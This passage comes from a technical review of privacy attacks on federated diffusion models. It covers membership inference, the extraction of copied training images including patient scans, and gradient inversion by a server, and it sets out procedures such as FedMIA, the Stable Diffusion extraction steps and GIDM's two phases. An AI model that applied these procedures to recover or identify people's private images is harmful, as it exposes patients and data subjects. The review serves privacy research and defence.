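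The ImageNet result is less reliable than the others because the members came from the original ImageNet and the non-members from a later collection, ImageNetV2, so an attack can partly succeed by recognising which collection an image belongs to. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) tests this problem with a "blind" classifier that does not use the model under attack. When the members came from one collection of faces and the non-members from another, this classifier found 99 per cent of members with less than 1 per cent false positives.

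In the same test, two attacks that use the model's gradients found about 95 per cent of members, slightly fewer than the blind classifier. A gradient shows how the model's parameters should change to fit an image better. It contains much more information than a single loss, but it can have millions of dimensions, so the attack takes a lot of computation and is prone to overfitting. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a success rate near 100 per cent for a gradient attack. The blind classifier's score is a reason to check where the non-members came from before trusting such a figure.

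Attackers can also improve the cutoff they apply to the signal. A plain image is easier to denoise than a busy one whether or not the model trained on it, so a single cutoff for all images misclassifies some of them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (2023) describes an attack that predicts a separate cutoff for each image. It needs only small additional models, whereas earlier attacks needed several "shadow models", imitations of the target that the attacker trains on data with known membership.

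All of these attacks require access to the network's noise predictions. Rao and colleagues note that SimA doesn't work against a service that returns only finished images. Guo and colleagues report that an early attack on finished images was much weaker because so many denoising steps separate the input from the output. Releasing only images should therefore make an outsider's attack harder, though not an insider's. Research in this area continues, and Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, infer membership using the noise from which generation starts.

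### What the server and other clients can add

The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the typical attacker in centralized training is a customer who uses the finished model, whereas insiders in a federation can observe the model as it trains.

The global model alone can reveal a lot about membership. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes an attack on a federated classifier that exploits how the classifier's output changes when an image loses resolution. The attack's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.89 for each of ten clients, so no client was much safer than the others, but the data were divided evenly among them.

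The global model reveals less clearly which client a record came from. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides non-members into records that no client holds and records that belong to a different client. Records from a different client are hard to tell apart from the target client's own, because the federation trained on both. In the paper's classifier experiments, however, the loss on members separated clearly from the loss on both kinds of non-member after about 60 rounds. The paper also reports that if only some clients defend themselves, the defended clients' records become easier to distinguish from those of undefended clients.

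A server that receives separate updates can compare the clients directly. Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *FedMIA*, presented an attack in 2025 that does this in every round:

1. The server scores how well each client's update fits the candidate record. The score is either the record's loss or the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient that the record would produce.
2. It takes the scores of all clients except the target, drops any extremely high ones in case another client holds the record, and fits a bell curve to the rest.
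3. It calculates what share of the bell curve lies below the target client's score.
4. It averages this share over all rounds and labels the record a member if the average is high enough.

For example, suppose the other clients' similarities average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the target's is 0.035. This is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the share is 0.93. One such round is weak evidence, because a non-member would score that high about seven times in 100. But over 300 rounds, a non-member's average share should be close to 0.5. If the rounds were independent, the standard deviation of that average would be about 0.017, so even an average of 0.56 would be strong evidence. The rounds are not independent, because each starts from the result of the last one, so averaging over them helps less than this calculation suggests.

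Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained by ten clients over 300 rounds. Using the similarity score, it identified 67 per cent of members on one CIFAR-100 network and 69 per cent on another, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A simple loss attack identified less than 0.4 per cent on either. On photographs of skin diseases, the detection rates were 62 and 32 per cent. If one candidate in 100 is a member, an attack with a 69 per cent detection rate is right about roughly 87 per cent of the candidates it flags as members.

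The attack was even stronger on uneven data, finding more than 98 per cent of members when each CIFAR-100 client held mostly a few classes. Some of that success comes from the labels, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If only one client has pictures of tigers, an attacker can guess where a tiger picture came from without studying any updates. The attack also improved with more local epochs and more clients. In a consortium of five hospitals, the server would have only four clients to compare the target with, which should make the bell curve less reliable.

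Zhu and colleagues say that secure aggregation blocks the attack, but they consider it costly.

### The attack on a federated diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues also tried their attack on a latent diffusion model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found 3.0 per cent of members on CIFAR-100 and 4.5 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. These rates are 30 and 45 times better than guessing, but far below the 67 to 69 per cent for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. The AUCs for the diffusion model were 0.62 on CIFAR-100 and 0.59 on Tiny-ImageNet.

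The classifier clients uploaded whole models or gradients, whereas the diffusion clients uploaded only embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that act as learned prompts. An embedding can hold much less detail about individual images than the millions of parameters that a client uploads under FedAvg, so these results don't show that diffusion models leak less.

Nobody seems to have published a membership attack on a diffusion model trained by clients that share weights, apart from this experiment and tests of defences such as Patel and colleagues' personalised method. Part of such an experiment would be straightforward, because under FedAvg the server could compute the candidate's denoising loss under each client's uploaded model and compare the clients as before.

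The version based on gradient similarity would be harder to transfer to diffusion models, because the gradient an image produces also depends on the timestep and noise, which the client normally draws itself. The server could average over many draws of its own, but the match would be less exact. If the server chose the timestep and noise, it could calculate the relevant gradient directly.

### Diffusion models compared with GANs

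The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between diffusion models and the GANs that Jin and Li attacked. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, trained both centrally on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with and without differential privacy. They trained 20 shadow models to calibrate each attack. In the table below, the private GANs are the ones that adapted their training schedule, which gave the best images:

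| Privacy budget ε | AUC, GAN | AUC, diffusion | FID, GAN | FID, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 0.74 | 0.75 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

Without privacy noise, membership inference attacks had almost the same AUC against diffusion models as against classifiers. With noise, the diffusion models leaked more membership information at every privacy budget. Better images don't fully explain the gap, because image quality was almost equal at ε = 1.

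Sebag and colleagues attribute the gap to how much a model's loss can change when one record is removed from the training data. They derive an upper limit on this change, which is higher for diffusion models because these models train for more steps and their loss puts large weights on timesteps with little noise. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the actual leak is larger. The large weights are also specific to the loss used in this study, whereas the simpler loss of Ho and colleagues weights all timesteps equally.

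The attacks weren't quite equivalent either. The attack on the GAN used the discriminator's output, which Jin and Li's clients never shared, so a server in their federation would have had less information. Sebag and colleagues also didn't report results at a low false-positive rate. At ε = 1, their attack on the diffusion model correctly flagged 36 per cent of members but also flagged 26 per cent of non-members. If one candidate in 100 were a member, fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged would be members.

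Do and Alabi found even less leakage when they trained diffusion models on 1,000 faces with differential privacy. At ε = 1, 4 and 10, all five attacks they tried had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53, but none used shadow models, so they may have been weaker than the attack on the digits. The formal guarantee limits what any attack can achieve:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no attack can find more than about 2.7 per cent of members when ε = 1, or about 55 per cent when ε = 4. The formula gives no useful limit when ε = 10, so the near-chance results at that setting apply only to the attacks that Do and Alabi tried.

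### What a fair comparison with classifiers requires

Comparing a diffusion model with a GAN doesn't show whether diffusion models leak more than classifiers, because a GAN is also an image generator. Testing that would mean training a diffusion model and a classifier on the same records, with the same clients, and giving the attacker the same access to each.

A fair comparison also requires the models to be overfitted to a similar degree. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) examines classifiers whose accuracy on training data exceeded their accuracy on new data by anywhere from almost zero to more than 50 percentage points. Those with larger gaps tended to leak more. A researcher could therefore make either a diffusion model or a classifier look worse just by training it for longer.

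The diffusion results have the same problem. Do and Alabi trained a model without differential privacy on 1,000 faces for 500 epochs, and the loss attack found 10 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Hu and Pang also used 1,000 faces but trained for up to 500,000 steps, and their loss attack found every member. If each batch contained 64 images, as in their test of differential privacy, they trained for up to 32,000 epochs. The datasets also differed, but the number of epochs probably accounts for much of the gap.

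Overfitting is hard to match exactly between the two kinds of model, because the gap between performance on training data and on new data is measured in percentage points of accuracy for a classifier and in squared error for a diffusion model. A practical solution would be to stop training each model when its performance on new data stops improving, as a careful developer would, and then compare how much each reveals about membership.

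The strength of the attack matters at least as much. On one of Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifiers, the best attack found about 370 times as many members as the simple loss attack. Comparing a weak attack on one kind of model with a strong attack on the other could therefore make either kind appear to reveal more. An attacker can also try a diffusion model at many timesteps, and Do and Alabi used records whose membership they knew to choose the best one. A fair test would allow the attack on the classifier as many records of known membership and as much computing.

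The published results don't meet these conditions. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues identified 67 to 69 per cent of members in federated classifiers at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while Do and Alabi identified 27 per cent in a centrally trained diffusion model at a less strict rate of 1 per cent. The classifiers seem to leak more, but Zhu and colleagues' attacker had separate updates from 300 rounds, while Do and Alabi's had one finished model.

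Diffusion models could plausibly leak more about membership than classifiers do, because each call to the network returns thousands of predicted noise values instead of a few label probabilities, and an attacker can repeat the call with different noise to get a more precise measurement. There isn't yet evidence that they do leak more, but existing evidence shows that they leak enough for a federation to take membership inference seriously.

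### Small local datasets and averaging

A hospital that trained a diffusion model alone on 1,500 scans would have nearly as little data as Hu and Pang used in their smallest experiment. If it joins a federation, the global model is trained on several times as many scans, which should make each of the hospital's scans harder to detect.

Averaging doesn't necessarily add protection. If each client takes one plain gradient step per round, FedAvg is equivalent to central training, so the global model would leak as much as a centrally trained one. If clients train longer between rounds, each local model fits its own records more closely, and averaging can remove part of that fit. Liu and colleagues used this effect to reduce copying.

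The server sees each local model before averaging. In the classifier experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the server's attack worked better when clients trained for more local epochs. Longer local training may therefore make records safer from other clients but more exposed to the server.

Shaji and colleagues trained on each brain scan once per round, for a total of 2,000 passes, four times as many as Do and Alabi made over their face images. A server that kept the uploads could compare those from the five sites in each of the 2,000 rounds. Because the sites differed in study phase or scanner maker, an attacker might also recognise a scan's site from its appearance, much as a label can identify a client when labels are split very unevenly among clients training a classifier.

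Another site in that federation would have less information than the server, because it could recover only a combination of the other four sites' updates. Secure aggregation would limit the server to almost the same information, but it would also rule out most backdoor filters.

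## Whether training across clients makes copying of training images more or less likely

An attacker can use membership inference only to check whether a record they already have was in the training data. If a model copies its training images, anyone who samples from it may receive a patient's scan without knowing what to look for. These copies can appear even when every client is honest, unlike the images that a malicious client plants with a backdoor.

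Researchers have rarely looked for copies of training images in federated diffusion models. Most of the evidence comes from models that one party trained on its own data. In some cases, that party trained models on separate parts of a dataset and then averaged them.

### A perfect fit would produce only copies

On any finite training set, the noise-prediction loss has an exact best solution. Given a noisy image x_t, the ideal network estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images:

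x̂_0 = Σ_i r_i · x_i, with r_i = exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_i‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t))) / Σ_j exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_j‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t)))

This is the average that makes membership inference possible, with the weights r_i written out. The term 1−ᾱ_t is the variance of the noise. As it shrinks, a small difference in distance produces a very large difference in weight.

Suppose again that the training set contains two one-pixel images, with values 2 and 6, and ignore the slight shrinking of the image. Partway through sampling, the noisy pixel has the value 3.5. The ideal estimate then depends on how much noise remains:

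| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight on 2 | Weight on 6 | Estimated clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 47% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 2.0 |

Sampling moves the pixel towards the estimate, which brings it closer to 2 and raises the weight on 2. Depending on the starting noise, the pixel ends at 2 or 6, but never at 4, even if 4 would be a plausible new image. In a real image, the squared differences add up over thousands of pixels, so one training image can dominate the estimate while the picture is still noisy.

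Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, show that a diffusion model that completely minimises its training loss can generate only copies of its training images. A model can therefore produce original images only if it has not completely minimised that loss.

### Why trained models usually stop short

Gu and colleagues trained a standard diffusion model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found no copies among 10,000 generated images at any point in training. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With 5,000 or 2,000 training images, copies appeared within 4,000 passes over the data. After 40,000 passes, more than 90 per cent of the images generated by a model trained on 1,000 images were copies, while a model trained on 5,000 produced far fewer.

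Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain this by comparing when a model starts to generate good images with when it starts to copy its training images. They trained networks of about 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. The generated faces became good after about 100,000 gradient steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 faces, a developer could therefore stop between about step 100,000 and step 300,000 and have good images without copies. These figures imply that with fewer than about 330 faces, copying would start before the images were good.

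The likely reason is that networks learn smooth functions first. The smooth part of the ideal solution is much the same for any large sample of faces. The jagged part, which makes the estimate jump from one training face to another, depends on the particular sample and takes much longer to learn. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two times mathematically for a simplified network with a fixed random first layer. In that network, the time to learn the general pattern doesn't depend on the dataset's size, but the time to fit individual examples grows in proportion to it.

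Copying starts later with more data, and not only because the model sees each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every gradient step, so that every model had seen each of its images equally often after the same number of steps, and copying still started later in models trained on more data.

The step counts don't apply in other settings. These experiments used plain gradient descent with momentum, whereas most developers use the Adam optimiser. In tests on synthetic data, Adam produced the same two phases in far fewer steps.

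Wider networks learned to produce good images sooner, but they also started copying sooner. Both times shrank together between 1 million and 16 million parameters, so the dataset size needed for good images without copies hardly changed. Gu and colleagues measured the largest dataset that a model would copy almost completely after very long training. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised this size from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Making it deeper increased copying only up to a point. Low resolution had a larger effect, since a model could almost completely copy a dataset of about 8,000 images at 8 by 8 pixels.

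More recent work tries to identify more precisely when models start copying training images. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds the model size at which copying begins by comparing the training loss of a model that has learned the general distribution with that of a model that has stored some of the training images. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) finds that models are most prone to memorisation at intermediate noise levels. At low noise, a network trained on 1,000 images denoised new images differently from the ideal solution, but it still generated training images, presumably because the earlier, noisier steps had already determined which image would appear.

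Labels can also cause copying. When Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the share of generated images that were copies rose from zero to more than 65 per cent. A federation that conditioned its model on something like a record number might therefore make copying much more likely without improving the images.

### What attackers have extracted

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known extraction attack. The paper counts an image as extracted if an attacker who doesn't have it can make the model produce something very close to it, with a root-mean-square difference of at most 0.15 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

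They first attacked Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with 890 million parameters and 160 million training images:

1. They took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates.
2. They generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all.
3. For each caption, they looked for a group of at least ten nearly identical images. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so a picture that keeps coming back is probably a copy.
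4. They compared these pictures with the training images.

The attack extracted 94 images within the threshold and 13 more that people judged to be near-copies, which makes 107, though the paper gives the total as 109. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the attack deliberately looked for duplicated images. More than half of the extracted images were photographs of a recognisable person.

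A diffusion model can copy an image that isn't duplicated in its training data. Nasr and colleagues extracted three of the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen, and each of the three occurred only once. The same method failed on 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion. Google had trained Imagen, the larger model, for longer on less data. The Imagen result is more relevant to a hospital, where the patient with the most unusual scan may also be the easiest to identify.

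They also trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images. A fixed distance threshold didn't work here, because almost any two pictures of blue sky are close together. They instead looked for generated images that were much closer to one training image than to the 50 next-closest ones. This identified 1,280 different training images, or about 2.5 per cent of the dataset. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this test relied on several models and a training set that the researchers could search. The test proves that copies exist, but an outsider without the training set would have to recognise them some other way.

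These findings are compatible with Gu and colleagues' count of zero, because Nasr and colleagues generated about a hundred times as many images, and a test of 10,000 images can easily miss rare copies. In a comparison of models that other teams had published, a million images from the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues contained copies of 232 training images, and a million from a later diffusion model contained copies of 301. The five GANs each copied between 49 and 150. The GAN that copied 150 had the same FID as the diffusion model that copied 301, so image quality doesn't explain the whole difference between GANs and diffusion models.

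A classifier can also memorise training data, such as the label of an unusual image, but it has no sampling procedure that would return the image itself. An attacker can search for an input that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, but Nasr and colleagues describe the results of such attacks as representative examples of the class.

Nasr and colleagues also offer some evidence that membership inference works better against diffusion models than against classifiers. Their shadow-model attack identified just over 70 per cent of training images in CIFAR-10 diffusion models at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, while the same kind of attack had identified under 20 per cent in strong classifiers. They acknowledge that developers often train diffusion models for far longer, which may account for part of the gap.

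### Copies of patients

Medical datasets are usually small, so copying should be more common there. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained latent diffusion models on four kinds of scan and generated as many scans as each training set contained. The ranges in this table come from two different implementations:

| Scans | Size of training set | Training scans that the model copied | Generated scans that were copies |
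|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

On average, the models copied 37.2 per cent of the training scans, and 68.7 per cent of the generated scans were copies.

To find copies, Dar and colleagues trained a separate network to give similar codes to a scan and to flipped, rotated or slightly altered versions of it. They counted a generated scan as a copy if its similarity to a training scan was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 5 per cent of training scans were that similar to any real scan in a validation set.

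This definition is broader than that of Nasr and colleagues. Two experts graded 50 of the X-rays flagged as copies, and each decided that six were not copies. They judged most of the others to be copies with small structural differences, such as a missing vessel. One expert considered only six to be exact copies, and the other 13. With 10,000 generated X-rays, the detector also wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of real X-rays that the model was not trained on. That is too few to explain the 33 per cent it flagged among training X-rays.

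Dar and colleagues found that training on more data reduced each patient's risk of having a scan copied. With the number of passes through the data fixed, the model copied about 54 per cent of 5,000 training X-rays, compared with 18 per cent of 20,000. Training for longer increased copying on all four kinds of scan. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the scans during training reduced the share of X-rays copied from 33 to 6 per cent, but it barely helped on coronary CT and sometimes made the generated images worse.

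Releasing only generated images does not protect the training images here, because ordinary sampling produces the copies. A hospital that published a synthetic dataset like these would be publishing slightly altered copies of many of its patients' scans.

### Whether the client's data or everyone's data counts

In a federation, both the size of each client's dataset and the size of all the clients' data combined matter. If clients take a single gradient step per round, copying should start when it would with central training on the pooled data. If they train for a long time between rounds, each local model starts to fit its own, smaller dataset. By Bonnaire and colleagues' rule, a model trained only on one of five equal shares would start to copy after a fifth as many steps as a model trained on all the data. Their experiments did not involve clients, so applying the rule here is an inference,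 and averaging the local models might interrupt the local fitting before it produces copies.

The local models are therefore probably at greater risk than the global one. In the first stage of FedDDPM, for example, the server receives models that were each trained on about 500 CIFAR-10 images, few enough for a model to copy almost all of them. But the clients trained for only 400 passes, and Gu and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of generated images were copies after 100 times as many. We can't tell from the size of the dataset alone whether those models copied their training images.

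Uneven data could add to the risk. Gu and colleagues found slightly more copying when all the images came from one or two classes, as a specialised clinic's might. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models copy under-represented classes more than common ones. A rare disease that only one hospital treats would be under-represented across the federation.

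In their federated brain-scan study, Shaji and colleagues trained for long enough to make a copying test worthwhile. The five sites made 2,000 passes over what must have been more than 6,000 scans. In one experiment, Dar and colleagues also made 2,000 passes over a set of 5,000 brain scans, and their detector marked 7.4 per cent of those scans as copied. False alarms could account for much of that figure, and the two studies used different models and scans. However, many people in the federated study had several scans, which may act like near-duplicates and make copying more likely.

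### Training on shards and averaging the results

The best evidence that averaging can reduce copying comes from the shard experiments that Liu and colleagues modelled on federated learning. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was at most 0.4 times its average distance to the 50 nearest. After plain training on CIFAR-10, 111 of 65,536 generated images were copies. With their method the number was 14, and the FID was slightly better, so the model hadn't avoided copying simply by learning less.

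The method does more than average models, though. It also skips training images on which the loss is unusually low, since the model may already be memorising them. The follow-up paper, *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, separates the two steps and also reports looser thresholds:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Copies at 0.4 | Copies at 0.5 | Copies at 0.6 | FID |
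|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 111 | 465 | 2,030 | 8.81 |
| With skipping | 26 | 154 | 976 | 11.36 |
| With skipping and ten averaged shards | 14 | 117 | 839 | 8.34 |

Skipping accounted for most of the reduction in copying. Adding shards reduced the remaining copies by 46 per cent at the strictest threshold, but by only 24 and 14 per cent at the looser ones. The shards mainly helped by restoring image quality lost through skipping. The breakdown has no result for shards alone, so we don't know how much averaging would reduce copying without skipping.

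The effect was also large on a small dataset of about 5,000 dog pictures. Plain training produced 12,344 copies, or 19 per cent of all generated images, and the combined method reduced this to 1,811.

Adding shards didn't consistently reduce copying. With all the follow-up paper's additions switched on, there were 14 copies with two shards, six with five, ten with ten and 21 with 15. The number of passes between averaging steps had no consistent effect either, with 21 copies at 25 passes, ten at 50 and 21 at 100. These counts are so small that chance could explain some of the differences, but they fit the idea that splitting the data has two opposing effects: averaging reduces copying by diluting what only one model has learned, while smaller shards increase it by giving each model less to learn from.

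Real federated learning differs from these experiments in ways that mostly make copying harder to prevent. The follow-up method gives every shard the same mix of classes. It also moves the quarter of images that each shard skips most often to the next shard, so that no single model keeps training on them. Hospitals can't do this without sharing the scans that federation is supposed to keep on site. They could still skip low-loss images locally, because that requires only their own data and model.

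The reported counts also cover only the averaged model. In a federation without secure aggregation, a server could sample from the shard models too. The shard experiments involved no real clients, but they are better evidence than the *PDFed* results that averaging reduces copying, because in them the model that copied less made equally good images.

### An analogy from language models

Researchers have compared central and federated training more directly for language models. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with three clients and three rounds of FedAvg. They gave the model the first 30 tokens (short pieces of text) of a training record and used a plagiarism detector to check whether the model's continuation resembled the rest of any record. The detector counted exact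 matches, paraphrases and similar ideas.

| Task | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.56% | 0.43% |
| Dialogue | 3.42% | 3.99% |
| Question answering | 2.15% | 2.92% |

The percentages give the share of openings that led to a match. Federation reduced copying on one task and increased it on two, so there was no clear trend. An earlier study found that federated training reduced memorisation, but its researchers tested unusual phrases they had planted in the data. Udsa and colleagues think this explains the difference. Averaging may well dilute an odd phrase that only one client has, but have little effect on ordinary text that resembles other clients' data.

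An opening from one client's data could also produce text from another's. In question answering, 1.45 per cent of openings produced text from the same client, compared with 0.81 per cent for each of the other clients. In dialogue, the rates were almost equal, at 1.53 and 1.45 per cent. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since two clients' texts can express similar ideas.

This experiment is only an analogy for diffusion models. It began with a pretrained language model and lasted three rounds, while the brain-scan federation trained for 2,000. An image generator that starts from noise also has no opening text to continue. The closest equivalent is to give the model half of an image and let it fill in the rest. Nasr and colleagues did this with 100 images and found that the reconstructions were much closer to the original when the model had trained on that image. A client with a cropped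 scan of another hospital's patient could try this with the global model.

### FedDiff and its copying test

Mendieta and colleagues ran one of the few tests for copying of training images in diffusion models trained by clients. In their system, FedDiff, each client trains a diffusion model of about 5.8 million parameters for 200 passes over its own data and sends it to the server once. The server generates labelled images from each model and trains a classifier on the combined images, without ever averaging the models.

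This worked well on very uneven data. In the standard setting, ten clients each held only a few classes. Without differential privacy, the final classifier was 87 per cent accurate on pictures of clothing, 71 per cent on microscope images of tissue (PathMNIST) and 57 per cent on CIFAR-10. Averaging the clients' classifiers once gave about 30, 22 and 19 per cent. Training the diffusion models with differential privacy (DP) reduced accuracy considerably:

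| Dataset | No DP | ε = 50 | ε = 25 | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 86.8% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Tissue | 70.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 32.9% | 31.8% | 27.8% | 21.5% |

For the copying test, Mendieta and colleagues generated five images for every training image. They scored each with a version of Nasr and colleagues' measure:

score = (distance to the nearest training image) / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest training images)

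An image counted as a copy if it scored below 1, meaning that its nearest training image was less than half as far away as the average of the 50. At ε = 50, the weakest privacy setting, no image on any of the three datasets scored below 1. The lowest scores were about 1.3, which puts the nearest training image at 0.65 times the average distance. These images wouldn't have counted as copies even at the loosest threshold of 0.6 in the shard experiments. People who compared the closest pairs would also have seen clear differences.

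The test covered only models trained with DP, so it can't show that federation alone prevents copying. That would require repeating the test on clients' models trained without DP. The test also provides no evidence about whether averaging reduces copying, because the server doesn't average the models.

It doesn't even establish that DP prevented the copies. Each of the ten clients had an average of about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and made only 200 passes over them, which may have been too little training for copies to appear even without DP. The images generated under DP also lacked detail, and a model that can't generate sharp images can't closely reproduce its training images. Adding noise doesn't always stop copying, either. Liu and colleagues found 148 copies after a modified form of DP training that scaled the noise to the size of the gradient, compared with 111 after plain training.

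The small size of the models may also have reduced copying, since Dar and colleagues found that smaller models tended to copy less. But Bonnaire and colleagues observed copying in networks with between 1 million and 16 million parameters, so a model with 5.8 million isn't too small to copy, at least on simple greyscale faces.

### Copies that a test can miss

FedDiff's score compares images pixel by pixel, so it can miss a copy that the model has shifted or rotated slightly. A generated scan can also reveal a patient without copying any particular image. *LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) distinguishes degraded copies of a training image from new images of the same person. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of new identities, its detector found 69.6 per cent of degraded copies and 20.6 per cent of degraded new images of a known person. The best existing methods found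 56.9 and 6.3 per cent respectively. Even if one of these detectors found nothing, it could therefore have missed many cases, especially when the model has learned what a patient looks like from several scans.

Copies are also harder to find in a federation than at a single hospital, because finding them means comparing the generated images with the training images, and no participant holds all of the training images. The hospitals could solve this by each checking the same generated images against their own scans and reporting any matches before release. The check can be fast, since Dombrowski and colleagues' detector compares an image with 122,825 training images in 1.3 milliseconds. However, each hospital would have to trust the others to do it properly.

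## Whether the server can rebuild images from a client's updates

In every training round, each client sends the server an update computed from its images. Without waiting for the finished model, the server can try to rebuild those images through gradient inversion, which searches for images that would have produced the same update. The server can do this while following the protocol exactly, so clients have no way to notice.

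### What a gradient contains

A gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter. In the simplest case, the server can calculate the input exactly from the gradient. Suppose a neuron receives an image of two pixels, 3 and 5, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of the neuron's output. The gradient is then 6 and 10 for the two weights and 2 for the bias, and dividing the first two numbers by the third gives back 3 and 5. If the batch also contains an image with pixels 1 and 9, for which the loss rises by 1, the gradients add up to 7, 19 and 3. The division now gives 2.3 and 6.3, a blend of the two images.

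Deep networks mix the pixels through many layers, so an attacker usually has to search. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, give the standard objective. For a classifier with a known label y, it is

x̂ = argmin over x′ of ‖∇_θ L(θ, x′, y) − g‖²

Here g is the gradient the client sent and x′ is the attacker's guess. The search starts from a random picture and often takes thousands of adjustments. For a diffusion model, the objective becomes

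x̂_0 = argmin over x′ of ‖∇_θ ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x′ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε, t)‖² − g‖

Unless the server drew ε and t itself, it has to search for them as well.

Hidden noise doesn't make the search impossible in principle. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review of gradient inversion, proves that if a batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters, some other batch produces exactly the same gradient. Counting the hidden noise values as well doubles the number of unknowns. For a model with 5.8 million parameters and colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, this lowers the limit from about 118 images per batch to about 59. A single image is far below either limit, although Du and colleagues expect attacks to fail at batch sizes well below the limit.

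How much an update reveals also depends on the timestep. The image affects the gradient only through x_t, where the factor √ᾱ_t shrinks it. At t = 1,000 this factor is about 0.006, so an error of 0.01 in the attacker's estimate of x_t becomes an error of about 1.6 in the image, on a scale from −1 to 1. Updates from late timesteps should therefore reveal little, even to a server that knows the noise. At early timesteps, the network receives a nearly clean image.

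### Searching with the federation's own generator

GIDM, the attack that Huang and colleagues designed for federated diffusion models, has two phases. In the generative phase, the server searches over starting noise instead of pixels:

1. It draws starting noise and lets the trained diffusion model turn it into an image.
2. It computes the gradient that this image would produce.
3. It adjusts the starting noise so that the gradient moves closer to the client's, and repeats.

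For a model trained on faces, every guess is then a plausible face. This phase takes a lot of computation, because each guess can take 1,000 denoising steps, and Huang and colleagues made 5,000 guesses for one example face. The colours became accurate early and the outlines more slowly, but the hair, facial details and background were still wrong at the end. Doubling the number of guesses didn't fix them.

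In the second phase, the server stops using the generator and adjusts the pixels directly, starting from the image it has already found. In the example, this took 1,500 further steps.

The 2024 preprint tested GIDM on images of 128 by 128 pixels, with noise and timestep known to the server. Huang and colleagues compared it with two attacks on classifiers, DLG and InvG, which they adapted to diffusion models. The table shows structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images:

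| Attack | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| DLG, adapted | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| InvG, adapted | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GIDM, generative phase only | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GIDM, both phases | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The adapted attacks recovered little more than the colours, while GIDM's images were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. GIDM's second phase doesn't use the generator, but it still raised the similarity of the bedroom images to the originals from 0.54 to 0.99. The details it added must therefore have come from the client's gradient.

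### When the client keeps the noise to itself

When the noise is private, Huang and colleagues search for the image, the noise and the timestep together. The attacker keeps a score for each of the 1,000 timesteps and uses the highest-scoring one. The attacker updates the image and the scores at every step of the search, but updates the noise only in alternate blocks of 50 steps, because changing everything at once makes the search unstable.

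In the preprint, this version (GIDM+) reached an SSIM of 0.54 on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The better of the two adapted attacks reached 0.25. The preprint also reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 52.6 decibels, which would normally mean an almost perfect copy. PSNR is another way of writing the mean squared error:

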